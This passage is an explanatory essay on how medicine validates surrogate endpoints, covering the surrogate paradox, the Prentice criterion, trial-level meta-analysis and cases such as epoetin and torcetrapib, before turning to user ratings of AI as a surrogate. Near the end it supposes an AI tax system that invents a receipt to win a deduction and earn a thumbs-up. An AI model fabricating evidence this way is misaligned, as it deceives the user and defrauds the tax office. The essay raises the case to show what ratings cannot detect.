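This can happen even when the surrogate harms no one. Chen, Geng and Jia invented an example about heart-rhythm drugs in which a good surrogate raises survival in both of two types of patient. In the first type, who make up 30 percent of patients, 98 percent survive with a good surrogate and none survive without it. In the second type, 99 percent survive with it and 98 percent without it. The drug raises the share of patients with a good surrogate from 2 to 99 percent in the second type, but lowers it from 98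 to 79 percent in the first, whose survival depends on it. Averaged over all patients, the drug raises the share with a good surrogate by 62 percentage points, and a good surrogate raises survival by 30 points, but the drug lowers survival by about 5 points.

The numbers are extreme because the example is only meant to show that such a case is possible. It is hard to know how often real treatments behave like this, because that depends on how the same person would respond with and without the treatment, and nobody can observe both.

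### The haematocrit trial

A 1998 trial by Besarab and colleagues shows the conflict between prediction and treatment effect in real patients. People with kidney failure usually become anaemic because their kidneys make too little of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Doctors measure anaemia with the haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that red cells occupy. Epoetin, a synthetic version of the hormone, had partly restored patients' haematocrit, and the trial tested whether restoring it fully would prevent deaths and heart attacks.

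Researchers randomly assigned 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease to one of two haematocrit targets. One group received enough epoetin to keep their haematocrit at about 30 percent, and the other received more, to raise it to a normal 42 percent.

In both groups, patients with a higher haematocrit were less likely to die. According to Fleming's talk at the Institute of Medicine, each additional 10 points went with a 30 percent lower risk. The larger doses raised the average haematocrit by nearly 10 points, which suggested that deaths would fall by at least 25 percent. Instead, the death rate was about 30 percent higher. There were 183 deaths among the 618 patients with the normal target and 150 among the 615 with the lower one.

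The investigators stopped the trial early, when a benefit had become very unlikely. For deaths and heart attacks together, the relative risk was 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.9 to 1.9. The trial alone therefore doesn't prove that the larger doses did harm, but it is strong evidence against the predicted 25 percent reduction, which would be a relative risk of 0.75, well below that range. Later evidence makes harm more likely. The CHOIR trial, published in 2006, treated 1,432 patients with less advanced kidney disease. Those with the higher target had about a third more deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital admissions for heart failure, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

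Two of VanderWeele's sources probably explain the result together. Patients in each group had the same target, so the ones who reached the highest values were those whose bodies responded best to the drug. Infection and inflammation weaken that response and also make death more likely. A high haematocrit was therefore partly a sign of good health, which a larger dose could not provide. Fleming attributed the excess deaths to off-target effects, probably including blood clots. Clots at the sites where dialysis machines connect to patients' blood vessels were more common in the larger-dose group.

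### Why a stronger correlation does not solve the problem

A stronger correlation with death would not necessarily have made haematocrit a reliable surrogate. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) showed that even a perfect correlation within both the treated and untreated groups is not enough. On a graph of the true endpoint against the surrogate, a perfect correlation places all of a group's patients on a straight line, but the two groups may have different lines. Suppose a patient's risk of death in percent equals the marker's value without treatment and twice that value with it. A drug that lowers the average marker from 10 to 6 then raises the average risk from 10 to 12 percent.

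Baker and Kramer thought this could easily happen with adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes become cancerous. Trials had shown that aspirin makes adenomas less common, and most bowel cancers are thought to begin as adenomas. But some adenomas would never become dangerous. Suppose 100 people would develop 40 adenomas, four of them dangerous, and half of the dangerous ones would become cancers, for a total of two cancers. A drug that prevented 15 harmless adenomas would cut the number of adenomas by more than a third and prevent no cancers. If it also made one more adenoma dangerous, the expected number of cancers would rise to 2.5. In both cases all the cancers come from adenomas, so the marker is on the causal path.

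Baker and Kramer's real example was finasteride, a drug that shrinks the prostate. In a large prevention trial, fewer men on finasteride than on placebo developed prostate cancer, but more developed the high-grade kind that is most likely to kill. Baker and Kramer treated death from prostate cancer as the true endpoint, which nobody had yet measured. Researchers reported those deaths in 2019 and found no increase with finasteride. The worry was reasonable, but high-grade cancer was also a misleading surrogate.

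Doctors can also weaken the link between a surrogate and survival by changing treatment in response to the surrogate. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, consider this arguably the most important reason why good predictors fail. For example, some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, and those with no invasive cancer left at surgery have had a complete response. Patients without a complete response may then receive more aggressive treatment. If that treatment works, it helps the patients for whom the first drug did less, so two drugs with different response rates can lead to the same survival.

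The breast cancer data fit this account, although they don't prove it. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those who had a complete response faced less than half the others' risk of relapse or death. But how much a new treatment raised the response rate barely predicted how much it reduced relapses and deaths. Direct effects of the treatments and confounding could produce the same pattern. Buyse and colleagues argue that mechanisms like these can explain it without any difference in how the drugs act on the original tumour and on cancer that has spread.

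### Conditions that rule out the paradox

Researchers have looked for conditions under which a treatment that improves the surrogate cannot make the outcome worse. VanderWeele's three questions are the least formal approach. If the answer to each is "probably not", we can be more confident in the surrogate. But answering them requires judgement about biology, and the cardiologists who prescribed flecainide might well have answered "probably not" to all three.

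In 2011, Wu and colleagues proposed conditions that investigators can check in a trial that measures both the surrogate and the true endpoint. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) presents them as two requirements. First, in at least one group, treated or untreated, people with a better surrogate must do at least as well as people with a worse one. Second, at every level of the surrogate, treated people must do at least as well as untreated people.

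It is easy to see why this works if the first requirement holds in the untreated group. Begin with the survival of that group, and imagine giving its members the better surrogate values found in the treated group while keeping the untreated survival rate at each value. Average survival cannot fall, because better values go with equal or better survival. Then replace the untreated survival rate at each value with the treated one. Average survival cannot fall here either, because treated people do at least as well at every value. The result is the actual survival of the treated group. (This assumes that the treatment shifts the whole range of surrogate values upwards, and not just the average.)

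The direct-harm example violates the condition that compares treated and untreated people. Among those with a good surrogate, 75 percent of the treated survive, compared with 90 percent of the untreated. Every case of the paradox violates at least one of the conditions, but a beneficial treatment can violate them too. If the direct harm were 3 percentage points instead of 15, the treatment would raise survival by 2 points and still violate the condition. Meeting all the conditions is therefore reassuring, but failing one doesn't show that a treatment is harmful.

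Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) emphasize a more serious limitation in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*. Checking the conditions requires data on the true endpoint, and a trial with those data has already measured whether the treatment helps. Investigators need the surrogate for the next trial, where they measure nothing else. They can rely on the earlier check only if the surrogate and the true endpoint are related in the same way in both trials, which they cannot test with the new trial's data. A newer method, presented by Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026) in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, can screen the activity of thousands of genes for possible surrogates, but it has the same difficulty and needs assumptions to exclude the paradox.

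Yin and colleagues proposed a condition that rules out the paradox in a new trial that measures only the surrogate. It applies when the surrogate and the outcome each have two values, and its basic form assumes that the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. Investigators need to know how untreated patients fared in an earlier study, how common a good surrogate value is in the new trial, and how much the surrogate affects the outcome on average. The paradox cannot occur if this average effect is above a certain threshold.

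In the example where treatment reached the wrong 60 percent of people, the threshold is 32 points. Only 32 percent of people die without treatment, so the people whom the treatment fails to reach could account for at most 32 points of the surrogate's average benefit. Any benefit beyond that would have to go to people whom the treatment does reach. The actual benefit is 10 points, so the condition correctly does not rule out harm. No condition that uses only this information could do much better, because some harmful pattern always fits the same data when the benefit is below the threshold. The condition is hard to apply in practice because researchers need to know the surrogate's causal effect, and they can seldom change a surrogate without using a treatment that does other things too.

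Hsiao and colleagues instead ask how different the new trial would have to be for the treatment to do harm. They start with the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome in one earlier trial, generate many altered versions of it, and calculate the treatment effect that each version implies for the new trial. The surrogate offers little protection if slight alterations are enough to produce harm, but the paradox is less likely if it takes drastic ones. They applied the method to data from two HIV trials. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) extends the method to cases with several earlier trials, which show how much the relationship actually varies from one to another. Researchers still have to decide which alterations are plausible, and a drug with an entirely new mechanism may not fit any of them.

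All of these methods concern averages, and an average can conceal harm to many individuals. Ma and colleagues constructed an example that meets the conditions of Wu and colleagues. In it, the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate never harms anyone. The treatment still harms 23.5 percent of people, but average survival rises by 3 points because the total gains among others are slightly larger. Ma and colleagues also cite warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but causes fatal bleeding in some of them.

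A trial can't show which patients these are, or how many, because each patient is either treated or untreated. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore consider a wide range of ways to pair patients' treated and untreated results, all consistent with the trial data, and score the surrogate on the worst pairing. A positive score means that, across that range, people whose surrogate improves more also tend to benefit more from treatment. A score of zero may mean only that the data are insufficient. To rule out the surrogate paradox, Liu and colleagues need further conditions on the average effects in addition to a positive score.

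## How medicine tests whether a surrogate is valid

Ruling out the surrogate paradox guards against one kind of error, but doctors and regulators usually also want to know how well a treatment's effect on a surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint. Statisticians first tried to answer this within a single trial, by testing whether the surrogate accounted for the treatment's entire effect on the true endpoint. This was nearly impossible to show, so most now compare treatment effects across many trials.

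### The Prentice criterion

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) gave the first formal definition of a surrogate. A measure qualifies only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. This means that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate must have no effect on the true endpoint, and vice versa.

In a trial that checks this, Z is the treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for the comparison), S is the surrogate and T is the true endpoint. The expression f(T | Z) means the distribution of T among people who received a given treatment. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) gives four conditions that follow from Prentice's definition. The table applies them to the invented treatment that lowered survival from 84 to 74 percent.

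| Condition | In symbols | In the example | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the true endpoint | f(T \| Z) ≠ f(T) | 84% of the untreated and 74% of the treated survive | Yes |
| The treatment affects the surrogate | f(S \| Z) ≠ f(S) | 40% of the untreated and 90% of the treated have a good surrogate | Yes |
| The surrogate predicts the true endpoint | f(T \| S) ≠ f(T) | 80% survive with a good surrogate and 78% with a poor one, if we pool two groups of equal size | Yes, barely |
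| Once we know the surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more | f(T \| S, Z) = f(T \| S) | With a good surrogate, 90% of the untreated and 75% of the treated survive | No |

Here, "the Prentice criterion" means the last condition, which is the hardest to meet. The example fails it because two patients with the same good surrogate result have different prospects if only one of them took the drug.

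A short formula shows why the criterion matters. Survival in each group is the survival rate at each value of the surrogate, weighted by the share of people who have that value:

f(T | Z) = Σ f(T | S, Z) × f(S | Z), summed over the values of S.

If the criterion holds, the first factor does not depend on Z, so the treatment can change survival only by changing how many people have a good surrogate. In the example, survival would have risen by 5 points, as expected from the surrogate, instead of falling by 10.

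The four conditions match Prentice's definition exactly only when the surrogate has two values. Buyse and Molenberghs give a counterexample with three values. The true outcome is bad for 20 percent of people with the best surrogate value, 50 percent with the middle one and 80 percent with the worst, whether or not they take the treatment. By moving people out of the middle, the treatment raises the share with the best value from 10 to 30 percent and the share with the worst from 30 to 50 percent. The treatment changes the surrogate a great deal and the surrogate satisfies the criterion, but 56 percent of people have a bad outcome with or without treatment.

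A bigger problem is that nobody can prove the criterion holds. Researchers would have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect once they account for the surrogate, but a trial that finds no such effect doesn't prove there is none.

Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys central vision. The true endpoint was the loss of at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the surrogate was the loss of at least two lines after six months. The drug did harm, with 54 percent of treated patients losing at least three lines by one year, compared with 38 percent on placebo. The surrogate strongly predicted the true endpoint. Of the patients who had lost at least two lines at six months, 80 percent had lost at least three at one year, compared with 17 percent of the others.

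The drug multiplied the odds of the bad outcome by 1.93 before any adjustment and by 1.44 after adjustment for the surrogate. The remaining 44 percent increase is not small, but with only 190 patients it was no longer statistically significant, so on a simple reading the surrogate passes. The smaller the trial, the more easily a bad surrogate passes a test of this kind.

### The proportion of the effect explained

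In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin suggested estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate explains, instead of asking whether it explains everything. Call the treatment's effect on the true endpoint β, and its effect after adjustment for the surrogate β_S. The proportion explained is

PE = (β − β_S) / β.

The proportion is 1 if adjusting for the surrogate removes the whole treatment effect, so that β_S is zero, and 0 if adjusting makes no difference. Freedman and colleagues proposed accepting a surrogate when the lower end of the plausible range for this proportion exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

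In the eye trial, the surrogate explained an estimated 0.45 of the treatment's effect, with a plausible range from −0.30 to 4.35. That range extends below 0, which would mean the surrogate explained none of the effect, and above 1, which would mean it explained all of it. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated that ten times as many patients with the same results would have narrowed the range to between 0.22 and 0.75, which still covers both a poor surrogate and a fairly good one.

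The estimate is unstable because it divides by β, which trials rarely measure precisely. If the true effect is near zero, a small error in β changes the ratio greatly. Freedman and colleagues estimated that β should be more than four times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), about double what ordinary statistical significance requires. Few trials achieve this, and in those that do, the effect on the true endpoint is already clear, so there is little need for a surrogate.

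The other defect is that the "proportion" is not really a proportion, because it can fall below 0 or exceed 100 percent even with unlimited data. In the invented example, the treatment lowers survival by 10 points overall and by 15 among patients with the same surrogate value, so the formula gives (−10 + 15) / −10, or −50 percent. If the direct harm were only 3 points, the treatment would raise survival by 2 points and the surrogate would explain (2 + 3) / 2, or 250 percent, of the benefit. When a drug helps by one route and harms by another, the two effects partly cancel, and dividing one of them by the net effect can give almost any number.

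Real trials produce such values too. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) reports case studies with a proportion of 1.34 for progression-free survival in advanced ovarian cancer and −0.94 for a symptom scale in a schizophrenia trial. For advanced colorectal cancer, the estimate was 0.51, but the plausible range ran from −4.97 to 5.99.

Buyse and Molenberghs showed that the proportion explained combines two quantities that should be measured separately. The first is the individual-level association, which is how closely the surrogate and the true endpoint track each other among patients on the same treatment. The second is the ratio of the treatment's effect on the true endpoint to its effect on the surrogate. In the eye trial, the individual-level association was strong and fairly precisely estimated. The ratio was much less certain, with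 a plausible range of 0.20 to 3.15, although the estimate of 0.94 looked ideal. A single trial also gives only one ratio, and using it to predict the next trial assumes that the ratio never changes. Molenberghs describes this as drawing a regression line through the origin and one point.

### Why patients with the same surrogate value are not comparable

Both the Prentice criterion and the proportion explained compare treated and untreated patients who have the same value of the surrogate. Randomization balances the two groups at the start, but the surrogate is measured later, when the treatment may already have changed it, so randomization doesn't make this comparison fair. *Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) describes the resulting distortion as selection bias.

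Suppose half of the patients are robust and half are frail. A good surrogate result raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, from 80 to 90 percent in robust patients and from 50 to 60 percent in frail ones. Without treatment, all of the robust patients and none of the frail ones have a good result. The drug gives half of the frail patients a good result and has no other effect.

This drug acts entirely through the surrogate, and it raises overall survival from 70 to 72.5 percent. The untreated patients with a good surrogate are all robust, and 90 percent of them survive. A third of the treated patients with a good surrogate are frail patients whom the drug has helped, so only 80 percent of that group survive. Comparing these two groups makes the drug appear to directly kill one patient in ten, although it harms nobody.

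Researchers can adjust for differences they know about and have measured, such as age. But they often don't know what determines a marker's level, as Wolfson and Henn point out, so they don't know what to adjust for. The same bias can also act in the opposite direction and hide a direct harm.

Principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin proposed in 2002, avoids this bias by grouping patients by the pair of surrogate values they would have with and without the treatment. The treatment can't alter that pair, just as it can't alter a patient's age or sex at the start of the trial, so treated and untreated patients within a group remain comparable. If a surrogate is good, the treatment should have little or no effect on the true endpoint in patients whose surrogate it doesn't change, and a clear effect in those whose surrogate it does. In the example, the drug raises survival by 10 points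 in the frail patients whose surrogate it improves and has no effect on survival in everyone else, so the surrogate passes this test.

Researchers cannot observe which group a patient belongs to, because each patient is either treated or not, and so only one of the two marker values can be measured. Assumptions can supply some of the missing values. If the marker is a breakdown product of the drug, for example, every patient's untreated value is zero. Researchers must still estimate what level each placebo patient would have reached on the drug. Wolfson and Henn conclude that the method helps where such assumptions are believable, and that elsewhere laboratory work on mechanisms may teach us more.

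### One point for each trial

The alternative is to compare whole trials instead of patients who share a surrogate value. Daniels and Hughes published a version of this approach in 1997, and Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues published the most widely used one in 2000. Stijven and Gilbert (2025), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, call it the gold standard.

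Researchers collect randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint. For each trial i they estimate the treatment effect on the surrogate, α_i, and the treatment effect on the true endpoint, β_i. Each trial then becomes one point on a graph, with α_i on the horizontal axis and β_i on the vertical. They fit a line through the points:

β_i = a + b × α_i + error.

The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in β_i that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on a sloping line, so that the effect on the surrogate determines the effect on the true endpoint, and 0 if knowing the first effect doesn't help predict the second. Each point compares two complete randomized groups, so the selection bias in the frail-and-robust example doesn't arise.

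The same data yield an individual-level R-squared, which measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are related among patients in the same trial and on the same treatment. It can be high even when the trial-level R-squared is zero. The next table shows this with five invented trials of different drugs. In every comparison group, 40 percent of patients have a good surrogate result. Of these patients, 80 percent survive, compared with 50 percent of the rest, so overall survival is 62 percent.

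| Trial | Rise in the share with a good surrogate | Survival on the drug with a good / poor surrogate | Change in overall survival | Change if the drug acted only through the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 80% / 50% | +3 points | +3 points |
| B | 20 points | 72% / 42% | −2 points | +6 points |
| C | 30 points | 75% / 45% | +4 points | +9 points |
| D | 40 points | 66% / 36% | −2 points | +12 points |
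| E | 50 points | 68% / 38% | +3 points | +15 points |

In all ten groups, the survival rate is 30 points higher among patients with a good surrogate, so the surrogate would be very useful to a doctor trying to identify patients in danger. But the drugs also affect survival directly, by amounts that differ from drug to drug. The best-fitting line through the five actual results is flat, and the trial-level R-squared is zero. Knowing that a sixth drug had raised the share of patients with a good surrogate by 45 points would therefore not help predict its effect on survival. If the drugs had acted only through the surrogate, as in the last column, the R-squared would be 1.

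The trials of breast cancer treatment before surgery come close to this pattern. A complete response predicted a better outcome for individual patients, but Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level R-squared of only 0.03 (plausible range 0 to 0.25). Some researchers still argued that the response should count as a surrogate because it predicts individual outcomes so well. Buyse and colleagues reject that argument, and the invented trials show why they are right.

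Trial-level validation needs many trials that ran long enough to measure the true endpoint. The treatment effects in those trials must also vary, since a line can't be fitted reliably to a cluster of similar results. Nobody randomly assigns drugs to trials, so the line describes a pattern among past trials and doesn't prove that the surrogate causes anything. Buyse and colleagues consider this acceptable for prediction. A reliable pattern is useful even if nobody can explain it, provided the next trial follows it.

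### How large an effect on the surrogate is enough

R-squared is easier to judge as a margin of error. Suppose the treatment effects on survival vary between trials with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Without the surrogate, we could predict a new drug's effect to within about 9.8 points either way, with 95 percent confidence. Even with unlimited data, using the surrogate would leave (1 − R²) times the original variance. With an R-squared of 0.85, the margin shrinks to 3.8 points, and with 0.46 it is 7.2 points. With the 0.03 from the breast cancer trials, it is 9.7 points, almost the same as without the surrogate.

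Burzykowski and Buyse turned this into a decision rule in 2006 by introducing the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which we can predict a beneficial effect on the true endpoint with stated confidence. Suppose that the fitted line passes through zero and that each extra point of improvement on the surrogate corresponds to a 0.3-point gain in survival. A drug that improves the surrogate by 20 points then has a predicted survival benefit of 6 points. With an R-squared of 0.85, the prediction interval runs from 2.2 to 9.8 points, so the whole range is beneficial. With an R-squared of 0.46, it runs from −1.2 to 13.2 points, so the drug could be harmful. The surrogate threshold effect is about 13 points at the higher R-squared and 24 at the lower one.

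Real thresholds are higher, because both the line and the new trial's estimate of the effect on the surrogate are uncertain. For a weak surrogate, the threshold may be larger than any effect a drug has ever had on it, in which case no realistic result on the surrogate would be convincing. Using the threshold also discourages people from treating any statistically significant improvement in a validated surrogate as proof of benefit, which is a common mistake.

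### Surrogates that have passed

After surgery for colon cancer, some patients still have traces of the disease too small to detect. Fleming said in his talk at the Institute of Medicine that about half of patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes would relapse and die within five years. Chemotherapy trials therefore need years of follow-up to measure survival. In 2005 Sargent and colleagues pooled 18 such trials with 20,898 patients to see whether disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, could replace survival as the endpoint.

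Disease-free survival could serve as a surrogate for overall survival. Across the trials, the treatment effects on the two endpoints had a correlation of 0.92 (an R-squared of about 0.85). In 23 of 25 treatment comparisons, both endpoints led to the same conclusion about whether the treatment worked.

Fleming concluded from this case that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". Recurrence worked well in those trials because death usually followed soon after. Of the patients whose cancer had returned within three years, 91 percent were dead within five. That left little time for anything to break the link between recurrence and death, but it also meant that using recurrence as the endpoint shortened follow-up by only about two years.

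Early breast cancer that carries the growth-promoting protein HER2 is a partial exception. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of eight trials with 21,480 patients in which disease-free survival had a trial-level R-squared of 0.85, although they excluded one trial with an outlying result. It takes about 6 years for 20 percent of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20 percent to die, so using the surrogate could halve the wait for results.

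Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, is the best-known successful surrogate outside cancer. HIV drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying, so viral load is closely tied to the cause of the disease. In a 1997 trial, ACTG 320, researchers randomly assigned 1,156 patients with advanced infection to two drugs or to the same two plus indinavir. Adding indinavir suppressed the virus much further. In less than a year, 6 percent of the patients on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 percent of those on two. The death rate alone was 1.4 percent on three drugs and 3.1 percent on two.

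One trial can't establish a trial-level association, and the pooled evidence is more qualified. A meta-analysis of 16 trials of an older class of HIV drugs, published in 2000, found that each tenfold fall in a patient's viral load was associated with about half the risk of AIDS or death. But its investigators warned that two trials could show similar differences in viral load and quite different effects on disease. Fleming thought viral load was "probably" a reliable surrogate if a treatment kept the virus undetectable for a year in patients whose CD4 counts were already below 150. Such patients are likely to fall ill soon, so here too researchers could measure the true endpoint fairly quickly. He noted that a surrogate would be much more useful in people at an earlier stage.

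### How often cancer surrogates pass

Most cancer surrogates do worse than these. In 2015 Prasad and colleagues reviewed published analyses that had compared treatment effects on a surrogate with treatment effects on survival across cancer trials. Of the 65 correlations they found, only 15 (23 percent) were at least 0.85 (an R-squared of about 0.72), which they classed as high. Another 16 (25 percent) were of medium strength, and 34 (52 percent) were 0.7 or lower, so the surrogate accounted for less than half of the variation in survival effects. These figures exclude the many surrogates that nobody has tested.

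Surrogates have passed these tests more often in earlier-stage cancer than in advanced disease. Buyse and colleagues list disease-free or relapse-free survival as a good surrogate after surgery for colon cancer, stomach cancer, melanoma and HER2-positive breast cancer, and metastasis-free survival as a good one in localized prostate cancer. In advanced disease, tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival have failed as surrogates in most solid tumours. One exception is advanced ovarian cancer, where progression-free survival had a trial-level R-squared of 0.94 in the trials that Molenberghs analysed.

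A surrogate can also pass validation and later become a weaker predictor. In ten early trials of treatment for advanced colorectal cancer, with 1,744 patients, effects on progression-free survival predicted effects on overall survival almost perfectly, with an R-squared of 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, the R-squared was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues think the change came from better treatments after progression. When little could be done for a patient whose cancer had grown, delaying growth delayed death. Once doctors had other effective drugs to use after progression, overall survival depended less on how long the first treatment had delayed it.

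### What a 2026 task force recommends

The FDA relied on surrogate endpoints for about 60 percent of the new drugs it approved over two decades, and most surrogates used for approvals lacked high-level evidence of validity, according to Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues in *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*. This 2026 report from a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, advises the agencies that recommend which treatments a health system should pay for.

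The task force grades evidence on three levels. The lowest is biological plausibility, a believable account of how the treatment changes the outcome by changing the surrogate. This is necessary but not sufficient, and good data showing no relationship would override it. The next level is individual-level association. The highest is trial-level association, because it is the only one that concerns what treatments do. Bujkiewicz and colleagues warn that economic models that forecast longer survival from individual-level association are especially prone to the surrogate paradox.

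Their main recommendations are about how to produce and use trial-level evidence:

- State exactly which outcome the surrogate replaces, in which patients and for which treatment.
- Find the relevant trials by a systematic search, and where possible obtain the records of individual patients from many randomized trials.
- Estimate both the individual-level and the trial-level association.
- Allow for the fact that each trial only estimates its two treatment effects, and that the errors in the two estimates are related because they come from the same patients. An ordinary regression that treats every point as exact is unsuitable.
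- Carry the remaining uncertainty through to the predicted effect on the true endpoint, and to any decision based on it.

The task force doesn't set a pass mark, and it acknowledges that agencies disagree about whether to have one. Germany's institute for assessing health care requires the lower end of the plausible range for the correlation to reach a set minimum. Guidance for Britain's equivalent body suggests that a cut-off may not be necessary, and that agencies should look at the predicted benefit and how uncertain it is. The British approach seems better founded. For the same R-squared, the margin of error is wider when treatments vary more in their effects, so a cut-off can reject a surrogate that predicts well enough for the decision at hand.

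Few submissions to these agencies contain trial-level evidence, because it requires long follow-up in many comparable trials. Companies and researchers often keep patient records to themselves, though Bujkiewicz and colleagues consider sharing them an ethical imperative.

### Bridging from statins to torcetrapib

All of this evidence comes from past treatments. Bridging means using a surrogate validated for one kind of intervention to judge another kind, and the history of cholesterol drugs shows how it can go wrong.

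Statins lower LDL cholesterol by about 30 percent, mainly by reducing how much cholesterol the liver makes. Across statin trials, larger reductions in LDL went with larger reductions in deaths, and the ISPOR task force uses this relationship to illustrate trial-level association. Torcetrapib instead blocked CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into LDL. Blocking CETP raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol that people with healthier hearts tend to have more of, and lowers LDL, so the drug looked excellent on both measures.

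The manufacturer tested torcetrapib in a trial called ILLUMINATE. The trial enrolled 15,067 people aged 45 to 75 at high risk of heart disease and stroke, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). All of them took atorvastatin, a statin, and the investigators randomly assigned half to add torcetrapib and half to add a placebo. The investigators planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but stopped the trial in December 2006 because more patients were dying on torcetrapib than on placebo, as NEJM Clinician reported. The median follow-up was 550 days.

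| Measure | Result with torcetrapib |
|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol after a year | Up 72% |
| LDL cholesterol after a year | Down 25% |
| Systolic blood pressure after a year | Up 5.4 mm Hg |
| Heart attacks, strokes, coronary deaths and hospital admissions for unstable angina | Relative risk 1.25 (plausible range 1.09 to 1.44) |
| Deaths from any cause | 93, against 59 on placebo; relative risk 1.58 (plausible range 1.14 to 2.19) |

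That is about one extra death per 220 patients over a year and a half. The absolute risk was much smaller than in CAST, but very large numbers of people were meant to take the drug for years.

The rise in blood pressure suggests an off-target effect. Torcetrapib also increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and lowered potassium in the blood. Patients on the drug whose potassium fell more than average had a higher risk of death. But the investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

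Evacetrapib, a later drug that also blocked CETP, helps to separate the two explanations. It changed cholesterol even more than torcetrapib did, roughly doubling HDL and lowering LDL by about 30 percent. In *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, 12.9 percent of patients on the drug and 12.8 percent on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event over a median of 26 months. The relative risk was 1.01, with a plausible range from 0.91 to 1.11. Blocking CETP therefore doesn't seem to be dangerous in itself, which strengthens the case that torcetrapib's harm was off-target. But the trial also counts against the surrogate, because a large improvement in cholesterol brought no visible benefit, and a reduction in events of more than 9 percent is unlikely.

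An audience member at Fleming's talk suggested validating a surrogate on many kinds of drug to avoid such surprises. Fleming agreed that a surrogate becomes more credible if treatments with diverse mechanisms all show the same relationship, but he added that cholesterol had seemed to meet that standard until torcetrapib. He preferred to validate each marker separately for each class of drug. He was somewhat more willing to extend a result if the new treatment appeared to work by the same mechanism, as when someone proposes to judge a food by its effect on blood pressure.

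Some treatments that lower long-term blood sugar in type 2 diabetes have also harmed patients, and Fleming listed several. Troglitazone caused serious liver damage and left the market. Muraglitazar and rosiglitazone appeared to increase deaths, heart attacks and strokes. In the ACCORD trial, a strategy of lowering blood sugar to normal levels increased mortality. These treatments all improved the same marker, but they carried different risks.

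Stijven and Gilbert formally state the assumption behind trial-level validation, which is that the available trials are a random sample from a population of possible trials. The method's predictions hold for new trials from that population, but no calculation on the old trials can show whether a trial of a new treatment belongs to it. They give the example of all the late-stage COVID-19 vaccine trials that researchers could have run in 2020 and 2021. An antibody level that predicts protection across those trials may be a reasonable endpoint for another vaccine of a similar kind, but in principle the result doesn't extend to a vaccine with a very different mechanism.

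The first drug of a new class has no earlier trials of its own kind. Most agencies advise against carrying a surrogate relationship over from other treatments, but they still have to make decisions about such drugs. Bujkiewicz and colleagues describe how analysts assessing nivolumab, a cancer drug that releases a brake on the immune system, used a relationship estimated from trials of interferon. They suggest asking experts how far the relationship might differ for the new drug and widening the uncertainty to match. This represents the uncertainty better than applying the interferon relationship unchanged, but the experts could misjudge the difference, as torcetrapib's developers did.

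## What user ratings of AI would have to stand in for

Medicine's methods for validating a surrogate all compare it with a measured true endpoint, such as deaths in CAST. For user ratings of AI, there is more than one candidate for the true endpoint, so anyone who wants to validate the ratings must first decide which to measure.

Suppose an AI system prepares and files a user's tax return. The system claims a large deduction, the refund looks generous, and the user gives a thumbs-up. If the true endpoint is the user's satisfaction, the thumbs-up measures it fairly directly. But the endpoint could instead be benefit, meaning whether the system helped the user, judged later with all the facts. If the tax office rejects the deduction a year later and adds a penalty, the system didn't help. Or the endpoint could be alignment, which includes how the system treats other people and what it does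 where the user can't see. A system that invented a receipt to support the deduction was misaligned, even if the tax office never notices and the user keeps the money.

Ratings might therefore be a good measure of satisfaction, a fair surrogate for benefit and a useless one for alignment.

### Satisfaction as the true endpoint

Some researchers already treat user satisfaction as the outcome that matters. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that search researchers widely regard it as the gold standard for evaluating a search system. In their study of the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, users rated their satisfaction with a summary on a five-point scale in a pop-up. Wang and colleagues tested predictions of satisfaction based on clicks and reading times against those ratings.

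Pain relief is a good medical precedent. In his Institute of Medicine talk, Fleming considered how to test a painkiller in cancer patients near the end of life. Survival is critically important to them, but pain relief is the measure most sensitive to what a painkiller does. Only the patient knows how much it hurts, so the patient's report is as close to the outcome as anyone can get, and no later discovery could show that a patient who felt no pain had been in pain.

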